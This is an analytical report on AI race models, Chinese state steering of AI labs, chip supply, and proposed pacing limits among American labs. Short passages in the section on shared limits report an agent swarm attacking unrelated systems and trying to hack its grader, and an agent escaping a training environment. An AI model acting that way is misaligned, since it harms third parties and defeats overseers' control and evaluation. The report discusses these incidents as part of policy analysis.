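The example leaves out one benefit of having fewer labs. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing lab's experiments may be dangerous too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides contribute to the risk, each invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to the other. They invest half as much as when only the winner can cause a disaster if both contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1, neither knows its capability, and neither would have chosen complete safety anyway. A merger would remove this problem between the merged labs.

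### Newer models of market structure

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that another firm caused.

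More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda recommending fewer competitors and more support for each, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This supports mergers more strongly than the worked example does, partly because the firms here have no foreign rival outside the pool.

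Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding labs. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan fits the model to a three-lab case from an AI Futures Project scenario, with an 18-month race and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The other rows are calculated from the model.

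| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, meaning the monthly risks added together, by at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π.

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. The sensitivity κ is 0.075 and measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. With three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. With two labs, the hurdle is 5%. An extra lab raises the hurdle because each lab then takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the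 prize from.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed hazard instead, extra labs can make every lab slow down a little, although total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five. Each lab also keeps its own chips when the number of labs changes, so the two-lab row describes an industry where one lab has closed. In a merger, the remaining lab would also get the other lab's chips.

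The two papers differ on how much one careful lab can slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's three-lab case, rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, even when the careful lab nearly stops its own. Rivals may even speed up if the careful lab slows only slightly and the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

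### Why better information can raise the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' table of risks, the danger grows as the teams learn more. A team that doesn't know its position chooses a level of safety suited to an average race. Once it learns that it is just behind the leader, it has much more to gain by reducing safety, and the leader has to respond.

Private knowledge is usually less harmful than public knowledge because, as with extra teams, only weak teams take large risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. As μ rises, the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ^*n*, while the chance that the best two teams are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Private knowledge can be more harmful when both enmity and μ are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

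Emery-Xu and colleagues challenge the general warning by adding luck. In their model, a team that is ahead by *d* after subtracting safety wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

The parameter *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a team ahead by 0.2 wins 77% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the original model, in which the team with the better score always wins.

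When luck plays a part, disaster is no longer certain between tied rivals, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. Solving the paper's equations for a tie gives a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. When *m* is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.9, the safety level is 0.37 instead of zero. Luck also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the paper's main example, public information is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

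This probably favours openness among frontier labs at present. A lab that falls behind can recover with its next release, so a small advantage doesn't yet matter much. That would change if the first lab to automate its own research could gain a permanent lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for these patterns in history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race and sped up the American satellite programme. The cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them with the theory already in mind, and the missile race illustrates the effects of mistaken information as much as those of secret information.

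A lab can also choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare, but rivals may also infer that the lab has made progress and speed up. In the model, labs with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often. Ding mentions a case where news of progress had this effect. OpenAI reports that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

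In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still lower the risk of an accident if a lab's only benefit from giving them is preventing one, because the lab would stay silent if the rival's response did more harm than the warning did good. Paying labs to report weakens that guarantee, because a subsidy leads to more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

### When labs can respond to each other

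In all the models so far, labs choose only once. Real labs watch each other for years and can adjust. A lab with information about its rival can therefore slow down on the condition that the rival does too, and check that it has. The original model doesn't allow for this use of information.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops alone gains nothing before the disaster. But when each firm thinks the other might never stop, faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first.

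Their later paper lets firms slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and that disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. What happens depends on the hazard of racing:

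- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Even if both race, their profits grow by more than enough to make up for the risk.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, always racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

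When *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger can therefore make self-interested firms more careful if they recognise the danger.

Hidden models make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A firm that secretly races for time *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival can react. In the middle range, a joint slowdown survives only if *L* is short enough. This is a practical problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic both keep unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track progress inside the labs.

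This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, since the two papers are about different uses of information. A lab may cut corners if a public ranking shows that its rival is close, but it has one less reason to if an inspector reports that the rival has kept to an agreed pace. The same distinction would matter if states disclosed information to each other.

Experiments with people suggest that the ability to respond matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type that lasts at least five rounds. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move increases the chance that the company loses everything. Its rival loses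 nothing in that case, so the game leaves out the shared disaster central to the other models.

### Spillovers and customers

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed capability, but real labs learn from each other. Such spillovers shrink the lead, *D*, which lowers the leader's safety in their formula. They also lower enmity, *e*, because winning is less valuable when the winner can't keep its advantage for long. Safety improves only if *e* falls by a larger proportion than *D*. If spillovers cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, safety rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If enmity instead falls only to 0.8, safety drops to 0.25.

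Gan models the extreme case, in which every lab publishes all its findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps a lab win, and each lab still bears the full danger that its research adds to. The labs then choose the pace they would have agreed on together. The race takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Any delay in publishing restores some of the incentive to race, and Gan leaves out foreign labs, which could use the findings without publishing their own. Ordinary spillovers are slow and partial, so their effect is probably much smaller.

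A larger lead isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a capable but bitterly hostile laggard may use a technology before making it safe, and that the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up. In the formula *D*/*e*, the leader always wins, so the laggard never gets to use the technology.

Most of these models leave out customers. Gan's labs serve customers, but earn nothing from them that affects the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) does include a market, which teams share in proportion to their speed. If a team is found to have skipped precautions, however, nobody adopts its product. An unsafe team that works one and a half times as fast as a safe one would take 60% of the market instead of 50%, so, leaving aside the cost of precautions, a chance of discovery above one in six would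 outweigh the gain. Secrecy makes discovery less likely, and a single national project with no customers would not face this penalty at all.

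## Chinese labs under state direction

In the race model, a close and hostile foreign rival can cancel the safety benefit of merging American labs. In most merger proposals, that rival is China. China also has several competing labs, and its government has far more power over them than the US government has over Anthropic.

### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials register models, allocate computing power, buy AI services, arrange partnerships with state-owned companies and pass on instructions through the Communist Party. They have less need to take over a lab because they can influence it in so many other ways. The Review concludes that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to controlling its labs in practice.

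The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法* (2025), or Private Economy Promotion Law, gives private companies equal access to capital, technology and data, and bars officials from shutting them out of public procurement. Capable companies can lead national research projects. A government that takes a company's property must follow legal procedure and pay fair compensation. In return, companies must support the Party's leadership, Party organisations inside them provide political guidance, and their business abroad must not harm China's security or interests. A commentary on NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* page criticises the law for doing too little to make the government meet its obligations. A Chinese lab can go to court, but it could hardly rely on getting the kind of ruling Anthropic won in California.

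Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. This gave Chinese officials a routine way to hold back a model years before the US government improvised one in June 2026. If the reviews take equally long for every lab, they leave the gaps between Chinese labs unchanged. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, calls for better rules on filing, transparency and safety assessment, and for risk management throughout an AI system's life.

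Control over computing power could affect those gaps much more. The plan would have governments buy and lease computing services, and would strengthen a national system for monitoring computing power and matching it to users. An industry ministry official quoted in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) said the aim was to make computing power widely available and affordable for small businesses. That would help challengers. But when chips are scarce, officials could use such a system to favour one lab. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) puts planned investment in the network at about $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year. That is roughly 6% of what the world now spends annually on AI chips and data centres, though Chinese companies also invest heavily themselves.

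The state also acts through the companies it owns. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the largest of these has pushed them to invest in computing power and support open-source projects. Local governments also invest in labs. In March 2025, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. When cities back different companies, public money can keep more competitors in business than the market would.

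The five-year plan also uses rivalry to direct research. For key technologies, it endorses "horse racing", in which several teams work on the same problem, and open calls that let any qualified team take on a task. It would also let officials assign specialists to major national projects. In a separate chapter, on traditional industries, the plan promises to curb ruinous price competition through capacity controls, price regulation and industry self-discipline. Applying the same policy to AI models could soften competition much as common ownership does, even if no one owned shares in two labs.

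### Travel bans and a cancelled takeover

In 2026 the Chinese government tightened travel restrictions on people who work in AI. On 15 September it introduced exit bans for citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Prior (2026) notes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the rules can apply to engineers and company founders. Leading researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since early in the year. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission for even short trips abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

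Chinese officials became more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and then restricted American investment in companies with sensitive technology.

The travel rules make it harder for American labs to hire researchers away from Chinese labs, but still let researchers move between Chinese labs, such as from DeepSeek to Alibaba. Know-how therefore keeps circulating among Chinese labs, which should help them stay close to one another in capability. The rules may hurt these labs later, because ambitious young researchers who expect success to restrict their travel have a reason to emigrate before they become important.

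### How hard the Chinese labs compete

The leading Chinese labs are closer to each other in model performance than the leading American labs are. In Epoch AI's scores from late 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 0.7 points of each other. By August 2026, Moonshot had overtaken Alibaba and the three labs were 2.9 points apart, compared with 7.9 points for the top three American labs.

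| Lab | Late 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 145.1 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 145.3 | 156.4 |
| DeepSeek | 144.6 | 154.4 |
| Distance from first to third | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The two columns come from different fits of the index, so the distances are easier to compare than the scores. But the increase in distance is too small to prove divergence, because each score has a margin of error of around three points. The comparison also leaves out Zhipu and ByteDance, whose Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots.

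The labs compete for money and users as well as benchmark scores. Zhipu and its rival MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Before the Lunar New Year in February, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) to attract users to its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million. Companies sharing out a market under state supervision would have little reason to spend so much to win each other's customers.

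New competitors are still appearing. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Chip suppliers compete too. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon all displayed large AI computing systems at a Shanghai conference in July, where Sugon presented China's first domestically made cluster of 100,000 chips.

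State direction has evidently not ended the competition. It is harder to judge whether it has narrowed the gaps between labs, since they also publish their weights and can copy one another's methods without help from officials. Travel limits and public computing projects probably tend to narrow the gaps, but most are too recent to have had much effect on models released by August.

State direction can also cut labs off from foreign models they depend on. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude. If the labs did so and trained on the answers, they were distilling an American model, and a crackdown would slow them down. It would most hurt the labs that relied most on Claude, so it could change the ranking among Chinese labs while leaving them further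 behind the frontier.

### The chips China has

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much electricity the computers could use, looked for moving fans to see which buildings were running, and assumed those buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

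Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028. Part of the increase would come from a new building with room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, though Epoch expects only about 76% of that number to be installed. Based on those figures, each 950DT does about half the work of an H100 when both use 8-bit numbers, which is the measure used for all these comparisons.

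DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the same chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At half an H100 each, they would roughly match Horinger's present capacity. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions is easier for a new chip than training a frontier model, which requires many thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

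The table lists these sites alongside larger totals. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 910B chips by March 2026. A 910C combines two 910B processors, so the total counts each 910B as half a 910C.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | about 80,000 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |
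| All Ascend 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 900,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million |

Even if Beijing had gathered all of those Ascend chips in one place, it would have had less computing power than Colossus 2 has now. Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, including some rented abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Outsiders cannot reliably count these chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington would need to make chip sellers identify their customers before it could know how China uses its computing power.

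### What pooling would and would not achieve

Pooling saves more time when the supply of chips is growing slowly. If the chips available to Chinese labs double each year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Merging three equal labs would then save ln 3 / ln 12 of a year, or a little over five months, compared with about four months for three American labs. Merging five would save almost eight months. At the frontier's recent pace, five months of progress is about six points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the gap by which Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 in August.

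A single merger would fall well short of bringing China level with the best American model on sale, although on paper it could do so. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, but the labs' chips come from different makers, need different software and sit in data centres far apart. A national computing network can move customers' questions or small experiments to wherever chips are free, but it cannot easily make scattered sites work as a single machine. Many of the chips are also busy serving customers. The five-year plan proposes to assess the case for very large computing clusters, which suggests that planners know the network is no substitute for them.

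Pooling would not produce more chips either. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total computing power. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

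American export policy could change China's supply of AI chips faster than any merger. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues for keeping export controls and considers the effect of letting China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sale would add more than three times the computing power of all the Ascend chips in the table. The article estimates that China could not produce that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

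### Would China answer an American merger with its own?

Opponents of an American national project often warn that Beijing would respond in kind. The argument needs all of these claims to be true:

- Chinese leaders would see an American merger as a military project.
- They would expect it to give the United States a dangerous lead.
- They would believe that merging Chinese labs could reduce that lead.
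- They would be able to carry out a merger.
- They would prefer it to directing separate labs.

There is strong evidence for the military reading. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the work of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a lab's values override national security. Americans make a similar inference about China, although the Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. A full merger under the Pentagon would be much harder to explain as ordinary business than anything that happened in 2026.

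Fear of a dangerous lead is plausible but depends on what the merged project achieves. The Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harsher control:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists state guidance.
- AI contributes to a major safety incident or political crisis.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's security or its access to computing power.
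- American or allied labs pass a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Labs escape control over their computing power by using foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

An American merger is not one of the five conditions. It would matter mainly by making an American breakthrough more likely, which may be the most important of the five, according to the Review. If the merger saved less than four months, as seems likely, there might be no breakthrough for Beijing to react to. But if the project were secret, Chinese leaders would have to guess at its progress, and they could prepare for an American lead that did not exist, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles in 1957.

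Chinese leaders may be taking the most extreme possibilities more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay makes it easier to imagine Beijing treating AI as an emergency. But Beijing would not necessarily merge its labs to go faster, because a government that feared losing control of AI would also have a reason to slow its own labs and seek limits on everyone else's.

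The five-month calculation gives some support to the idea that merging would help, and a country short of chips has more reason than most to avoid duplicate training runs. But Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with perhaps an eleventh of the computing power. This suggests that China's labs make up for scarce chips with good engineering, which a badly run merger could easily damage.

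Beijing could force labs to merge more easily than Washington could. It can work through Communist Party channels and can legally take property if it pays compensation. Its travel rules would also make it hard for researchers to go abroad in protest, though they could still work less hard or leave the field.

The claim that Beijing would prefer a merger is the weakest. The Review argues that China's best labs need elite engineers, paying customers, open research and freedom to experiment, and that a nationalised lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. It predicts that if any of the five conditions arose, officials would begin with tighter licences, compulsory government access and control over chips. The Manus affair fits that prediction. When officials feared that foreign capital was taking a company out of their control, they cancelled the sale and restricted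 travel and investment, but left the labs privately owned.

China also gains influence abroad when its labs publish their models. If a merger of American labs took the best American products off the market, foreign companies would have more reason to build on Kimi or Qwen. China would lose that opportunity if it merged its own labs into a secret project. American consolidation could therefore give Beijing a reason to keep its labs separate and let them continue publishing at least the models it did not consider dangerous.

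Even if each of the five claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 33%. The claims are not independent, because a frightened government would be more likely to believe most of them at once. But the last claim seems well below 80% likely unless an American project produces something alarming.

A partial response is more likely than a full merger. Beijing could reserve the newest Huawei chips for one very large training run, assign researchers from several labs to it and let those labs keep competing for customers. The plan's provisions on clusters and specialist staff already suggest this approach. Outsiders would still see the same number of Chinese labs, and the clearest early sign of the change might be that the labs stopped releasing their best models with open weights.

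## Shared limits for American labs

In autumn 2026 the heads of several American labs began asking for an agreement among themselves to slow the race. Shared limits affect the pace of the race, and therefore the capability gap, but not the number of labs.

### From a call to slow down to an accord

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) urged frontier labs to agree on safety principles and on ways to make the race less intense. In July 2026, employees of the big labs wanted the US government to help plan a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

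Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in mid-September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

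He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models became dangerously capable. Labs would continue to train models, but more slowly, and in three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
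- Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. OpenAI was also slowing down on its own. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

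On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor and sets up a board committee to ensure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

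The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Some signatories were already following part of it.

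None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may develop AI, and on the day of the signing Trump said he would never stifle the technology. The accord therefore probably had little direct effect on the pace of development or the gap. Its regular meetings may matter more than its audits, because they give rivals a place to discuss limits.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A capability ceiling is an agreed level of capability that no lab may pass until it has met stated conditions. Labs can't agree on one without a way to measure how close they are to it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

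To calculate it, an evaluator runs a model on text it has not seen in training. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, meaning a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is always a quarter, its perplexity is 4. When the model gives the *N* correct fragments probabilities p₁ to p_N,

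loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower number therefore means a better model. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. A small difference in loss can mean a very large difference in what a model can do, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit.

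The measure has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss, as a commenter from the evaluation group METR points out in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify publishing them. He wants labs to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

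Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that without shared rules, careful labs would fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

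They also left open whether each lab may pass a threshold once its own safeguards are good enough, or must wait until the whole field is ready. Under the first rule, labs would compete on safety because the first to solve the monitoring problem could gain a lead, whereas under the second they would all restart together.

### What a ceiling does to the gap

Suppose a leader reaches the ceiling and has to stay there for six months. A follower is four months behind, which is 4.7 points on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The follower is still below the ceiling, so it continues at its usual speed. After two months the gap is 2.3 points, and after four months the follower reaches the ceiling, so the labs are level for the last two months.

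Anyone comparing the two models would see that they had completely converged. A lab that started eight months behind, as xAI and Meta did in the August ranking, would still be two months short of the ceiling when the limit ended.

The gap may then reopen. A limit on training prevents a lab from building a better model, but its researchers can still find better methods through small experiments. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this unused progress an overhang. The table shows how the example ends under different assumptions about what the labs do after they reach the ceiling.

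| After reaching the ceiling | Leader's unused progress | Follower's unused progress | Gap once both have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab improves its methods | none | none | none |
| Both improve them at half speed | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months (2.3 points) |
| Both improve them at full speed | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months (4.7 points) |
| Only the leader improves them, at full speed | 6 months | none | 6 months (7 points) |
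| The follower learns everything the leader finds | 6 months | 6 months | none |

The ceiling doesn't change the final result in the third row, because the follower spends its first four months catching up and has only two left to build a reserve. I think the second row is closest to what would happen over six months. Some methods prove useful only in large runs, which the ceiling forbids, but the labs could use the idle chips for many more small experiments. The longer a limit lasts, the more likely the last row becomes, since employees change jobs and secrets leak.

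Labs could also build up a reserve of chips during a limit. If a lab's computing power grows fourfold a year, it doubles during a six-month limit, and the lab can use all of it as soon as the limit ends. The labs that bought the most chips in that time would then pull ahead.

A shared limit that lasts long enough would erase the leading lab's lead, and lifting it could then be dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. While the limit holds, a lab gains little by skipping precautions, because it can't go past the limit anyway. The temptation to skip them returns when the limit lifts. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce that temptation, because each step offers a smaller prize.

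Larsen and colleagues still think a ceiling would be worthwhile because it delays dangerous capabilities. The overhang would make the ceiling harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the delay did good. That burst may never come if the limit lasts or the labs relax it gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which would move the outcome towards the first row. Such research is much harder to check than a large training run, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in one researcher's head.

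### Competition moves to what nobody measures

Kaplan welcomed the proposal in his reply of 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three weaknesses in a limit based on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A lab can also change its model's loss without changing the model's capabilities. A cap on pretraining would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path".

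His figures strongly support the first objection. The table combines figures from The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own capability index, which, like Epoch's, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
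| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had promised in 2024 not to let its loss fall below 0.90, it could still have built o1 and o3, but it would have had to cancel GPT-4.5, which was weaker than either. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. If Anthropic's units are similar to Epoch's, that is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The effect was smaller in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

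A ceiling on loss could therefore leave labs with equal pretrained models but very unequal products. The lab that was best at reinforcement learning would lead, and the others would invest in it too. Labs would also compete harder on price, on tools built around the model and on access to customers' data, none of which affects loss.

Pachocki acknowledged that his proposal neglects later training, and Larsen and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people, and such an AI could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add further limits alongside the cap. Labs now have no common limit, and a standard covering one stage of training would give them one to extend.

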